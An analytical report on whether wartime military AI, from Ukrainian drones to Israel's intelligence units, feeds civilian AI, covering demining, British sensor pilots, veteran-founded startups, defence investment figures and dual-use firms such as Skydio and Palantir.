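Mine clearance is the only documented civilian field using Ukrainian wartime autonomy, and no maker has shown that a named product runs on a model from the front. In October 2026, a South Korean newspaper report, *우크라 지뢰 제거에 드론·AI 투입…위험한 작업도 원격으로* (이, 2026), relayed the Guardian's finding that technology that advanced during the war, including drones, AI and remotely operated machines, now helps detect and remove mines. Drones and remote control are not autonomy, so even this case may owe little to the software that guides attack drones.

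The count is a minimum because a company selling survey drones has no duty to explain where its software came from, and might prefer not to mention a military origin. Other candidates are at an earlier stage. *Ukraine-made drones, navigation software primed for first exports* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reported that Ukrainian navigation software was close to being sold abroad. Exports could bring it to civilian operators, but would not necessarily do so. *174 тисячі квадратних кілометрів небезпеки* (Русецька) describes a new class of ultralight demining machines from Ukraine, which may be a civilian benefit of the war without involving any AI.

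Mine clearance is a sensible first civilian use because targets are common. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Three times Kyiv's area* (2026), one of its services has surveyed and cleared more than 230,000 hectares and neutralised more than 260,000 explosive items, slightly over one per hectare. Suppose each drone picture covers 100 square metres. If every item lay in plain view in a separate picture, 1 picture in 88 would contain one, and 89% of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example would be real. If only a tenth of the items were visible, 44% of the alarms would be real, still far more than on the railway.

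Missed items are the greater danger. If clearance relied on a detector that found 70% of the items, a 50-hectare field would still hold about 17 of them and would be unsafe to plough. Detectors can help survey teams decide where to look first, which matters because there is so much land to check. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September*, reports that the military cleared 1,347 hectares that month, with 132,000 square kilometres still to tackle. At that pace the military alone would need more than 800 years, although other organisations also clear land and surveys will probably show that much of it is clean.

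Detection models will also have to recognize new weapons. Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026) argue in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* that techniques from earlier generations no longer suit modern devices. A detector trained on butterfly and starfish mines has the same problem with newer mines.

### The British pilots

Britain's agreement with Ukraine began with two pilot projects, involving three companies: Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One of them turns buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor. A laser sends pulses of light down the cable, and tiny flaws in the glass scatter some of the light back. Footsteps or a passing lorry stretch the glass very slightly, which alters the returning light. The time it takes to return shows where the disturbance is:

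z = c t / (2 n)

Here z is the distance along the cable, c is the speed of light in a vacuum, t is the time and n is about 1.47 for glass. Light that returns after 100 microseconds has come from about 10 kilometres away. AI software then has to work out whether a person, a digger or a badger caused the vibration.

When the UK government announced the project in August 2026, it was about to install the system at a British defence site to guard against protesters and people gathering intelligence. It said that airports, prisons, railways and energy plants might follow. Civilian operators already use this kind of sensor. According to a company profile from ADS Group, a British defence and aerospace trade body, Sintela's fibre system is in use at sites including railways, highways, pipelines, power cables and the US border with Mexico.

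The Ukrainian data might therefore improve the recognition software, but the sensor came into civilian use without it. The government did not specify which Ukrainian data the project uses. Footsteps also sound different depending on the soil and the depth of the cable, so a prison would still need local recordings. Staff should be able to make these easily by walking and digging beside the cable while the system records.

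The other project explores low-power AI chips for drones, robots and autonomous systems. Their benefit to civilians would depend on the machine. A small drone might use 150 watts to hover, so cutting its AI chip from 10 watts to 1 would extend a 30-minute flight by less than two minutes. A field sensor has no motors, and on a 100 watt-hour battery it would run for 10 hours at 10 watts but about six weeks at a tenth of a watt. Wildlife cameras and bridge monitors could therefore benefit more than delivery drones, if the project produces a chip.

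Neither pilot is for air traffic control or train systems, the two examples the government gave of how the deal could transform public life. The rail use is plausible, since fibre sensors can detect trespassers and falling rocks. Pictures of tanks and infantry are poorly suited to air traffic control, because most aircraft report their identity and height by radio and the controller's hard task is to keep them safely apart. Britain's air traffic provider, NATS, was working on AI before the deal. In 2019 it tested cameras and AI at Heathrow to show controllers when a landing aircraft had left the runway, and it later joined a research project with the Alan Turing Institute on software that could direct aircraft. The Ukrainian pictures of drones might help airports with a separate security task, spotting drones near a runway.

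### Driving and robot data

Civilian companies that need data about moving through the world mostly collect it themselves. Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they drove for more than 6 million hours, over twelve times the half-million hours of Ukrainian drone footage that Enabled Intelligence released in 2026. Each car also carries more than a dozen cameras, though Waymo surely does not keep or label everything they record.

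The Ukrainian collection compares better in labelled images. Avengers Labs has 5 million annotated frames, while Waymo's public research dataset has roughly a million camera images, though driving companies' private collections are probably far larger. Drone video is of almost no use for training robots to handle objects, and the data collected for that purpose is growing quickly. The American company Generalist said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of robots handling objects and was adding 10,000 a week. At that pace, it would have passed half a million hours by the following spring.

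Driving companies also record on the kind of streets where their cars will work, with the cameras the cars will use, which keeps domain shift small. Avengers was built for a slower task. UNITED24 Media reports that it takes 2.2 seconds to detect an object, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 30 metres in that time. Combat footage is more likely to be useful when it shows things civilians have rarely recorded, such as people and vehicles filmed from above through smoke with thermal cameras. A company building drones for firefighters would need that kind of video and would find little of it in Waymo's archive.

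## Israel's military technology units and its startups

Armies can keep their footage and trained models, but their conscripts eventually leave. Israeli men serve for about three years and women for about two, so every year the army discharges a new group of people in their early twenties, some of whom have spent their service building intelligence systems. Many of these veterans go on to found companies. It is hard to tell whether the army made them good founders or selected teenagers who would have become good founders anyway.

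### How recruits get in

Unit 8200 is the army's large signals intelligence and cyber unit. In 2025, Microsoft stopped providing it with some services because of its surveillance of Palestinians. Unit 81 is smaller and builds devices and software for intelligence agencies. The Talpiot programme trains future defence researchers, and its graduates manage many of Unit 81's teams.

In *Unit 81*, a feature in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, Avner Paz Tzuk, who commanded the unit from 2007 to 2010, describes how it selects recruits (Shulman, 2021). About ten thousand recruits a year meet the initial criteria for the unit and others like it, several thousand reach the screening, and several hundred get in. Examiners give candidates a complicated problem and watch how they approach it, without asking them to write code. Any code they show is in a language the candidate has never seen.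 Many recruits take an intensive course in breaking into computer systems before they enlist.

Talpiot grew out of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, which exposed a gap between Israel's military research and what its soldiers needed. Two Hebrew University professors proposed the programme, and the chief of staff ordered it in 1979. It picks teenagers, who take a degree in physics, mathematics or computer science at the Hebrew University. The head of the Defence Ministry's research directorate approves each one personally, according to Globes' *Study: IDF Talpiot program excels in producing entrepreneurs*. Because Talpiot took six years to start and has run through war and peace ever since, its results are better evidence of the effects of patient military investment in education than of wartime urgency.

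Unit 8200's cyber training is more recent. The army recognised the field's importance in the late 1990s and introduced new selection procedures and courses for it (Reuven, 2023, *Is Israel the "Start-Up Nation" Because of Its Unique Security Situation?*).

### What veterans take with them

Unit 81 works rather like a contractor for intelligence agencies. An agency brings it a problem, and a team builds a complete system on a limited budget, knowing that it may be impossible to repair later. Sometimes several teams compete on the same task. Many soldiers stay beyond their compulsory service and leave in their late twenties, having managed dozens of people. Veterans told Shulman that they learned to start from a customer's problem, and that many civilian engineers instead start from a clever idea that nobody needs.

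Veterans of these units cannot take classified code or recordings with them, but they can take ideas. Gil Shwed, who served in Unit 8200, has said that his service gave him the idea for the firewall that his company, Check Point, began selling in the 1990s. Veterans who spent years breaking into networks also know what a company needs to protect.

The veterans' contacts may matter just as much. Assaf Rappaport, a Talpiot graduate who served in Unit 81, co-founded the security company Adallom in 2012 and hired a fellow veteran, Yevgeny Dibrov, as its first employee. After Microsoft bought Adallom, Dibrov founded Armis and recruited more veterans. Rappaport invested in Armis, and Dibrov later invested in Rappaport's next company, Wiz, which Google has since bought for $32 billion.

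Calcalist found that roughly 100 people who served in Unit 81 between 2003 and 2010 had founded 50 companies, which had raised at least $4 billion by early 2021. Of the 41 companies whose lines of business it listed, twelve sold computer or cloud security, and six were labeled as AI companies. Only one, a maker of systems for intercepting drones, had an obviously military product. The others included Hailo, which makes chips for running AI models on small devices, and Innoviz, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars. This is better evidence of a benefit to civilian AI than anything Ukraine's data platforms have produced so far.

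The article also claims that the unit's veterans found companies at a higher rate than MIT graduates do. Outsiders cannot check this, because censorship rules forbid publishing how many people left the unit in those years.

### The Talpiot study

Omer Doron, a Talpiot graduate, and Ilya Strebulaev, a finance professor at Stanford, studied about 50 years of the programme's graduates. Globes reported their results in April 2026. Of every 1,000 graduates, about 250 became entrepreneurs and about 30 founded a unicorn, a private company worth more than $1 billion. Six of every 1,000 graduates of Stanford's MBA programme founded one. Talpiot graduates founded about 10% of all Israeli unicorns. About 9% of the programme's graduates are professors at leading universities.

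The comparison with Stanford is striking but not very informative. MBA students are usually in their late twenties, and many want careers in banking or consulting. The study also counts founders rather than companies, so Wiz, where three of the four founders came from Talpiot, can add three people to the total. Stanford founders team up too, so it is hard to know how much this affects the ratio.

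Strebulaev himself has warned against reading too much into such counts. When he found that nearly a fifth of unicorn founders had attended Stanford, he told Stanford GSB (2021), the university's business school, that many founders of ordinary venture-backed companies had gone there too, so the figure did not show that Stanford caused the success. In Strebulaev (2026), in *The Best US Universities for Unicorn Founders*, he used a stricter measure:

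ratio = share of unicorn founders from a school / share of comparable funded founders from that school

If 18% of unicorn founders and 12% of other funded founders came from one university, the ratio of those shares would be 1.5. The same calculation for Talpiot would show whether its graduates do better than other Israelis who raise venture capital, but it could not separate the effect of the training from the effect of choosing a few dozen exceptional 17-year-olds.

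### The alumni accelerator

An association founded by former members of Unit 8200 runs 8200EISP, a programme for young companies. It offers mentors, workshops and introductions to investors, and takes no shares in return. Its website lists 204 startups, $1.4 billion in funding and 10 exits (sales of the company or stock market listings) in one place, and more than 220 startups, $1.6 billion and 18 exits in another.

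Either set averages about $7 million per startup, compared with about $80 million for the companies in Calcalist's survey of Unit 81. Many of the accelerator's companies were very young when they joined, so the two groups are not comparable. The programme also accepts any early-stage Israeli startup, so not all of its companies were founded by veterans. The figures therefore show what a veterans' network can offer outsiders. One 2020 participant, Maor Shlomo, later founded Base44, whose AI builds apps from written descriptions, and sold it to the website company Wix for a reported $80 million.

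### Would they have succeeded anyway?

The screening tests for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems and work with others, which founders also need. Rappaport began a mathematics degree at 16, two years before most Israelis enlist. He would probably have done well in any country with a technology industry.

The army also deserves some credit for his career. He told Shulman that he had no interest in computers before his service, so without it he might have become an excellent mathematician instead of founding security companies. The army may have more influence on which field talented people enter than on how successful they become.

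A famous unit can also help its veterans by impressing investors. Pavel Gurvich, who served in Unit 81 and co-founded Guardicore, said that foreign investors often asked whether he had been in the better-known 8200, and that he had stopped correcting them. If this made them more willing to invest, the reason was 8200's reputation, since he had not trained there.

The cutoff comparison that Howell and colleagues used for Air Force awards could also measure the effect of Talpiot's training itself. The Israeli army tests its candidates, so a researcher with access to the scores could compare how many people founded companies among those who narrowly missed Talpiot and those who narrowly got in. The Talpiot study, as Globes describes it, did not make this comparison.

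### Asali's study of conscripts

The best evidence on contacts comes from ordinary conscripts. Israel drafts men from the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority, but in practice exempts Muslim and Christian Arabs. Asali (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Future Earnings*, used this difference to estimate what service does to pay, with data from the 1995 census. Simplified, his equation was

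ln(wage) = a + b₁ Druze + b₂ Older + b₃ (Druze × Older) + controls

"Druze" is 1 for Druze men and 0 for other Arab men, and "Older" is 1 for men aged 25 or more, who are past the age of service. The coefficient b₃ measures how much more Druze men gain with age than other Arab men, and Asali attributes that extra gain to the army. The controls include education, marriage, working hours, place and industry.

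Druze workers aged 15 to 19 earned about 5% less than other Arab workers of that age, but those aged 25 to 34 earned about 26% more. After controls, Asali estimated that military service raised earnings by about 18% for the 25-to-34 group and 23% for men aged 35 to 44. An earlier US study that Asali cites found that white Vietnam veterans lost about 15% in earnings.

Looking for the reason, Asali found that Druze men who had served were no more likely than others to have studied beyond school or to live in the best-paid towns, but they had moved out of farming and construction into manufacturing, real estate and public administration. He concluded that contacts were the most likely explanation, since most large employers in Israel are Jewish and many Druze meet their future employers while serving. He could not test this directly, and he acknowledges that better Hebrew would also fit the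 results. Jobs open only to people who have served would fit them too.

The design compares men of different ages in a single year, so it has to assume that young Druze in 1995 resembled the older ones at the same age. Asali also ran the calculation for women, who should show no gain because Arab women do not serve. The estimates for Druze women were 7.6% and 12.6%. Neither is precise enough to rule out zero, but both are large enough to suggest that some of the men's gain did not come from army service.

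Most Israelis probably gain less from military service. In *Military Service and Future Earnings Revisited*, Asali estimated that service raised earnings in the wider population by 11.6% for men and 4.6% for women. None of this research covers elite units or the founding of companies. Contacts could plausibly help explain the startups founded by Unit 81 veterans, since contacts made there are presumably more valuable, but these veterans also received technical training that ordinary conscripts did not.

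The skills that veterans bring to civilian companies add something to the economy, but their contacts may only help them get jobs or investment over equally good applicants. Most Arab citizens of Israel have no access to the veterans' network.

### Who founded the famous companies

Mobileye, which makes cameras and software that help cars avoid collisions, is Israel's best-known contribution to civilian AI. It came out of a university rather than an intelligence unit, though people often mention it alongside army veterans' companies. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University, founded it in 1999 with the businessman Ziv Aviram. The company used Shashua's computer vision research to judge the distance to other vehicles with one camera, and it sold to carmakers. It still had an indirect link to military money, since Shashua had earned his doctorate at MIT, where the Pentagon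 had long funded AI research.

Other attributions are only partly right. Reuven credits Check Point to Unit 8200, while Globes lists it under Talpiot because another founder, Marius Nacht, was a graduate. Both are correct, so adding the two institutions' totals would count Check Point twice. Reuven also credits Adallom, Armis and SolarEdge to Unit 8200, whereas Shulman traces all three to people from Unit 81. He says 8200 alumni have founded more than 1,000 startups, but does not explain how they were counted. Since most Jewish men in Israel serve, almost any Israeli company has a founder who served in the military.

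### Orders since October 2023

The war that began with the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 greatly increased Israeli military orders from startups. In the war's first year, the Defence Ministry placed orders worth NIS 601 million with 86 startups and small companies, five times as much as in the year before, according to Globes' *Defense Ministry orders from Israeli startups jumps*. In the first half of 2026, orders came to about $330 million, or NIS 1 billion, twice as much as in the same period of 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Director General Meets Leading Defense-Tech and Startup CEOs on Strategy* (2026).

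Growth has been uneven, with startup orders falling from NIS 1.22 billion in 2024 to NIS 1.08 billion in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's defense-tech reaches record $40.8b. in funding*. About a quarter of the 2025 total came from foreign customers, according to Globes' *Defense Ministry orders boost Israeli startups* (2026), so the ministry's own orders that year were nearer NIS 800 million. Drones and other autonomous machines made up more than 32% of the value, followed by AI and digital products, according to the Israeli security news site iHLS. Ukraine's drone contracts were worth over twenty times as much as Israel's startup orders in the first half of 2026.

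Companies now advertise their products as combat-proven. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli defense-tech investment set to nearly triple to $1 billion in 2026*, Eitan Mandel of the Manufacturers Association of Israel said that most Israeli defence technology had been used in combat and then improved, and that development, which used to take about two years, now sometimes takes weeks. Lital Leshem, a founder of the investment firm Protego Ventures, said in the same article that battlefield experience is a strong endorsement, but companies must still meet foreign buyers' requirements. Some of her investors also worry about boycotts and sanctions.

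A civilian buyer can learn from the phrase that soldiers used a product, perhaps for months in dust and under jamming, but not how often it failed or whom those failures harmed. An army may accept a drone that crashes on one flight in fifty, but that rate would be intolerable above a city street.

### One billion, three billion or forty

Published totals for investment in 2026 differ by a factor of more than forty because they measure different things. The largest is a worldwide total from a Protego report, but The Jerusalem Post's headline presented it as Israel's. The article puts Israel's share at $846 million, about 2%. The middle figure, from The Jerusalem Post's *Israel shifts toward ‘Defense-Tech Nation’ as start-ups surge to $3b. in funding*, covers any startup that works with the Defence Ministry, whatever else it sells.

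| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $846 million | Private investment in Israeli defence, space and quantum computing companies | January to June 2026 |
| About $1 billion | Forecast of investment in Israeli defence technology | All of 2026 |
| Nearly $3 billion | Money that startups working with the ministry raised | January to June 2026 |
| More than $5 billion | Stock market listings and sales of startups working with the ministry | 2026, reported in December |
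| $40.8 billion | Investment in defence technology worldwide | January to June 2026 |

The claim that the $3 billion was three times the total for all of 2025 is doubtful. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Defense-Tech Companies Working With the DDR&D Raised Over $1 Billion* (2025) shows that the ministry's figure of over $1 billion for that year included exits as well as new capital. An exit mostly pays existing shareholders and gives a company little new money for development. The $5 billion figure, which Israel National News' *Israeli defense startups top $5B in IPOs and acquisitions* (2026) reported from a ministry official's speech, has the same problem.

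The $846 million is the most useful of these figures for judging the effect on civilian companies because it comes from a survey of the whole technology sector, which allows comparison with other industries. In that survey, described in Globes' *Israeli tech fundraising up 52% in H1 2026* (2026), companies with AI at the core of their product raised $1.6 billion and security companies raised $2.57 billion, with some companies counted in both groups.

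### Does the war feed civilian AI or starve it?

Defence does not appear to be draining capital from Israel's civilian technology companies, whose funding is growing. Israeli technology companies raised $7.6 billion in the first half of 2026, 52% more than a year earlier. Defence, space and quantum computing took about 11% of it, and the remaining companies still raised more than the whole sector had a year earlier. Foreign funds made up 69% of active investors, and some of them may have come to Israel because of the war, bringing money that would otherwise have gone to other countries.

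Young companies are in a worse position. Early-stage startups raised $719 million in the second quarter, down from more than $1 billion in each of the previous three. The survey attributes this to the stronger shekel, since startups raise dollars and pay salaries in shekels. Defence still accounts for a small share of new startups. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Report 2026* (2026) counted about 775 new startups in 2025, of which 5.9%, or about 46, were in defence and space, up from 1.4%.

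The war has also led people to start companies. Protego reports that a third of Israel's defence startups date from after October 2023, and Leshem says many founders are reservists who saw a need at the front. Some of these founders may later sell to civilians, as Unit 81's veterans did. But reserve duty also takes engineers away from work on civilian products.

Competition for engineers is the stronger reason to worry. The Jerusalem Post's *As AI hits software sector, defense-tech flourishes*, citing the recruitment firm GotFriends, reports that defence startups increased hiring by 20% and raised pay while other technology companies were cutting staff because of AI. Defence companies could be outbidding civilian ones or hiring people whom civilian companies no longer want. The second explanation fits software developers better, since total employment in Israeli technology rose by 6.2% to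 424,000. i24NEWS's *Israeli high-tech faces mounting brain drain amid AI disruption and war strain* (2026) also describes people leaving the country, a loss to both kinds of company.

A shortage of hardware engineers is limiting the growth of Israel's technology sector, according to Globes' *Hardware engineer shortage a national issue* (2026). Companies building AI chips and companies building military drones need many of the same engineers. Each one who moves into defence to fill a wartime order probably leaves one fewer for civilian AI, at least until universities train enough new ones, which takes years.

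## Companies that serve armies and civilians, and the flow from civilian AI to war

Yaroslav Azhnyuk started Petcube, which has sold a million cameras that let people watch their pets from work and throw them treats. After Russia's full-scale invasion he moved into weapons, and his company The Fourth Law now builds attack drones that steer themselves for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Israeli veterans made the opposite move, taking military skills into civilian companies.

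If AI mostly flows from civilian use to war, the first premise is doubtful, because armies would mainly be using what civilians already have and civilians could expect little back. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) cites a judgement that most of the biggest advances in AI over thirty years came from the commercial sector. Its examples include Google's AI, which the Pentagon used to analyse imagery in Project Maven, and Microsoft's HoloLens headset, which the US Army tested on soldiers.

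### What goes into a wartime drone

Adam Bry, CEO of the American drone maker Skydio, said in The Verge's *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines* that the drones on both sides in Ukraine are in large part direct descendants of consumer drones. Crews scout with camera drones from the Chinese company DJI, and the small attack drones were developed from racing quadcopters.

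Nobody can fly a quadcopter by setting the speed of four motors by hand. An autopilot does it, correcting the drone's tilt hundreds of times a second or more:

correction = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

Here e is the gap between the tilt the pilot asked for and the tilt the sensors measure. The first term pushes harder as the gap grows. The second builds up to counter a steady disturbance, such as an off-centre load, and the third keeps the drone from overshooting. A drone carrying explosives needs different constants from a racing drone, but the equation is the same. Hobbyists and university researchers wrote the best-known autopilots, including Betaflight, ArduPilot and PX4, and anyone can download them.

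The chips and detectors are civilian too. Skydio's X10 uses an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer sold to robot makers of all kinds, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. Investigators have found the same family of chips in Russian attack drones. The YOLO detectors, which also detected mines in the Italian and American test, began as a university project with public code. Their creator, Joseph Redmon, gave up computer vision research in 2020, partly because of its military uses.

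The Fourth Law combined such parts. Once a pilot has picked a target, the onboard computer flies the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour this takes 18 seconds, during which jamming the radio link has no effect. The neural network learned to recognise targets from hours of combat footage.

The war contributed the training data, a reason to combine the parts and a place to test the result, but civilians already had a version of the rest. Skydio's first product, for example, was a 2018 consumer drone that used cameras to follow a moving person and avoid trees.

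The answer also depends on how far back one looks, since satellite navigation and the early chip industry had military customers. But armies did not pay for most of the recent advances that made cheap autonomous drones possible.

### Armies and commercial language models

The case for a flow from civilian AI to war is stronger for language models. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and that December it opened a chatbot service to its staff, starting with Google's Gemini. Chinese researchers with military ties had already described a chatbot for intelligence work that they built on Llama, whose weights Meta had released publicly.

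An army can do much of this without training a model. It installs a commercial model on secure servers and indexes its own documents. When an officer asks a question, a search program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the question, and the model answers from them. The documents and access rules are the military part, and neither can be passed on to civilians.

*The GPT Dilemma* (2024) proposes a way to express the connection:

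conversion rate = y / x

If civilian models improve by x percent and military capability improves by y percent as a result, a ratio y/x close to 1 means that civilian progress passes almost entirely into military use. For example, if a better model answers 20% more questions correctly in an engineering firm and 16% more in a military planning office, the ratio is 0.8. The two kinds of capability have no common unit, so the ratio is more a way of thinking than a measurement. The four premises depend on the reverse ratio, from military gains to civilian ones, and nobody has even a rough number for it.

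The same paper notes that drones use different models from those of the leading AI companies. Azhnyuk made a similar point to NPR, comparing his software to a calculator. Drones and chatbots therefore draw on separate civilian sources, and a war that improved small detectors might not improve language models.

### Six companies

The six companies below sell, or might sell, to both armies and civilians. Only Palantir regularly reports how much of its revenue comes from commercial customers.

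| Company | Started with | What both sides use | Military customers | Civilian customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skydio | Consumer camera drones | Navigation by camera | Every US service, 29 allied countries | Power companies, police, transport departments; more than 3,800 organisations in all |
| Auterion | Open-source flight software | Operating system for drones | Ukrainian units | Makers of commercial drones |
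| Quantum Systems | Surveying drones | Winged airframe that takes off vertically | Ukrainian units | Surveyors |
| Palantir | Intelligence analysis | Software that joins up databases | US, British and Ukrainian forces | Large companies; about 45% of revenue in 2024 |
| Applied Intuition | Simulation for self-driving cars | The simulator | British defence ministry | Carmakers |
| The Fourth Law | Attack drones | Camera and guidance computer | Dozens of Ukrainian units | None reported |

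Four of the six companies moved from civilian towards military work, and The Fourth Law began with military work. Only Palantir moved from military towards civilian work.

### Skydio in Ukraine

Skydio is the best-documented case of a company changing a product because of this war and passing some of the change on to civilians. Two Skydio managers described how this happened at a 2024 company conference, in *From innovation to action*.

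When the invasion began, donors asked for every drone Skydio had. Skydio had built them to requirements the US Army wrote around 2015, with radios that used a single frequency band. It expected them to do badly against Russian jamming, and they did. Over the next two years, its staff went to Ukraine about 30 times. The company switched to a radio that covers several bands, then added software that moves the drone and its controller to another channel when there is interference. In July 2024, the newer drone passed the Ukrainian defence ministry's electronic warfare test, flying for almost half an hour and landing about six metres from its operator.

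To fly without satellites, the drone tracks features on the ground with its cameras and combines their movement with readings from its motion sensors. Skydio had done this for years, but only at low altitude. If the drone moves sideways by a distance d at height h, a feature shifts across the image by about

shift = f d / (p h)

pixels, where f is the focal length and p the width of a pixel. Suppose one metre of movement shifts a feature by 100 pixels at a height of 10 metres. At 100 metres it shifts by only 10, so an error of half a pixel grows from 0.5% of the distance to 5%. The company says it raised the working altitude about tenfold.

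The engineer in charge said that the camera navigation runs on both the military model, the X10D, and the commercial X10. A customer in the audience pointed out that X10 owners did not have the high-altitude version yet, and was told that it would be generally released very shortly. The radio has been slower to reach the commercial model. In February 2024 Skydio announced that it would soon offer channel switching to X10 owners, but at the conference later that year the engineer said the X10 would not have the same capability for the time being. Skydio's website describes the X10D, with its jam-resistant radio, as exclusively for military operators and federal agencies.

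This brings a wartime improvement into civilian use, but a modest one, since Skydio had the method before 2022 and the war extended its range. The improvement would help an inspector working under a steel bridge or between tall buildings, where satellite signals are weak. The account also comes from people selling the product.

Hardening a drone against enemy jamming does not protect it from every source of civilian interference either. In May 2026 the US Department of the Interior (2026) warned that handheld radios within about 30 centimetres of a Skydio X10 or X10D controller could cut its connection to the drone. In the simplest model, radio strength falls with the square of the distance, so a 5-watt radio 30 centimetres from the controller interferes as strongly as a 55-megawatt jammer a kilometre away. Soldiers usually worry about distant jammers, but a firefighter may have a radio clipped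 to the same jacket as the controller. Skydio is working on shielding and a warning for pilots.

Sources differ on how much of Skydio's business is civilian. Bry told The Verge that defence sales were growing quickly but were a shrinking share of the total. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, put defence at over half of $1.2 billion in bookings. Both could be right, because bookings include drones not yet delivered and the figures may cover different periods. The Army's March 2026 order of nearly 3,000 drones for $52 million must have raised the defence share for a while.

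### Palantir's route to business customers

Palantir has carried the most capabilities from government work into business. The payments company PayPal had used software to help analysts spot fraud, and after 2001 Palantir's founders applied the same idea to counterterrorism. The CIA's venture capital fund was an early investor. Their product, Gotham, gathers records from separate sources and finds links between people, objects and events, so an analyst can connect, say, a satellite picture to an intelligence report. American units used it in Iraq and Afghanistan.

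Palantir later built a second product, Foundry, for companies whose records were also scattered. Airbus used it to work out why production of a new airliner was running late. In 2024, commercial customers brought in about $1.3 billion of Palantir's nearly $2.9 billion in revenue.

Palantir began with a civilian idea, the government paid for years of development, and business customers got a mature product more than a decade after the company was founded. In the meantime, they could have bought data integration from IBM and others, so Palantir's success is stronger evidence that the capability can return to civilian use than that civilians would otherwise have lacked it.

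The war in Ukraine has not yet produced a clear second round of transfer from military to civilian use. According to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), Palantir staff in Kyiv adapt the software to front-line needs, and in 2023 and 2024 the company worked with the government on demining and on getting children back into classrooms safely. These projects benefit civilians in a country at war, but nothing published shows that a factory elsewhere runs on a feature that Palantir developed for the front.

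### Auterion, Quantum Systems and Applied Intuition

Lorenz Meier began PX4 as a student in Zurich and later co-founded Auterion to sell a supported version to drone makers. His company and the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall have together supplied Ukrainian units with more than 50,000 drones that can detect targets and steer themselves at the end of the flight, according to InternetUA's *Компанії SkyFall та Auterion домовилися про спільне виробництво дронів у Німеччині* (2026). The companies now plan a high-volume factory in Germany, according to Singsit's *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine* (2026). It will start with small attack drones.

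When military and civilian drones share software, a fix made for war could reach a crop-survey drone with the next update. Whether it does depends on the licence. PX4's licence lets a company keep its changes to the code private, so Auterion, which builds on PX4, can choose which lessons from Ukraine it shares. ArduPilot's licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to give the recipients its source code, but if the only recipient is an army, the improvements can stay there.

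Quantum Systems, a German company, sold drones for mapping land before its reconnaissance model went to Ukraine in 2022. The civilian and military drones share an airframe. A hovering drone has to produce thrust equal to its weight, while a winged aircraft whose lift is ten times its drag can cruise on a tenth of that thrust and stay up far longer on the same battery. Surveyors and artillery observers both want long flights. The company's design already met the civilian need, so the war mostly brought it many more customers.

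Applied Intuition makes software that tests self-driving cars in simulated traffic. In February 2026 its British arm won a contract to build a test bed for drone swarms, combining simulation with live flights, according to Macey (2026), in *Applied Intuition UK to Lead Dstl Consortium for Advanced Drone Swarm Development*. Simulation helps both customers for the same statistical reason. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p in each run, a tester needs about

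n ≈ 3 / p

runs. A fault that appears once in 1,000 flights takes about 3,000 flights to find, which is slow and expensive with real drones and quick on a computer. Better models of many machines moving at once might one day help carmakers simulate crowded junctions, but the contract covers only the programme's first phase.

### What pulls companies away from civilians

Skydio stopped making consumer drones in 2023. Bry said the company was too small to serve both markets well and saw more impact in business and government work. DroneXL's editor suspects that returns to investors mattered more. The arithmetic would favour leaving in either case. The number of drones a company must sell to recover a fixed engineering cost F is

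N = F / (m P)

where P is the price and m the gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. Sacra estimates Skydio's margin at 38%. To recover $50 million, the company would have to sell about 164,000 drones at $800 but only about 8,800 at $15,000, Bry's price for a basic X10. The true gap is probably wider, since a consumer drone competing with DJI would earn a thinner margin.

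Investors push in the same direction. UForce, a Ukrainian-British drone maker, raised $700 million from Western backers, including Britain's National Wealth Fund, according to *Ukrainischer Drohnenhersteller wirbt Millionen ein* (2026). The business school HEC Paris warns founders against designing a company entirely around the current wave of military buying. But that is a natural course for a company with wartime customers, which has little reason to seek civilian ones such as farmers. BlueBird Tech, for example, began as a volunteer drone group in 2023 and is now moving into missiles, as Orlova (2026) reported in *Inside Ukraine’s BlueBird Tech as It Moves From Drones Into Missile Systems*.

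Security rules have a more mixed effect. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission put DJI on a list that blocks approval of its new equipment, according to DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026). This also protects American makers in the civilian market, which gives them a reason to stay in it, but civilian buyers pay more. A volunteer fire department that used to get by with $800 drones would now have to pay $6,000 for Skydio's cheapest model, which is built for indoor use. Working with the military can also lead a company to lose suppliers. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, officially for selling drones to Taiwan, and cut off its only source of batteries. For months, Skydio rationed customers to one battery per drone.

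Export controls encourage companies to keep military features out of civilian models. Under American arms export rules, a part designed for a weapon can bring a product that contains it under the same restrictions. A company that wants to sell inspection drones abroad therefore has a reason to leave out a battlefield radio. This may be one reason Skydio has separate military and commercial versions, though the company has not said so.

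### What draws them back

The civilian market is large and does not depend on one ministry's budget. Bry expects work such as inspecting power lines and roads to become Skydio's biggest business. He also argues that a company serves soldiers best by succeeding with civilians, because an enemy with Chinese consumer drones benefits from the huge civilian market. The Next Web (2025) published a similar argument, that civilian products improve faster because they have more users and less bureaucracy.

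Military and civilian buyers also share some technical needs, and selling one design to both saves money. According to Bry, a drone for inspecting the power grid needs much the same sensors, flight time and reliability as one for scouting. In July 2026 Skydio (2026) announced that its whole current range, including the system police use to answer emergency calls, had joined the Pentagon's list of cleared drones.

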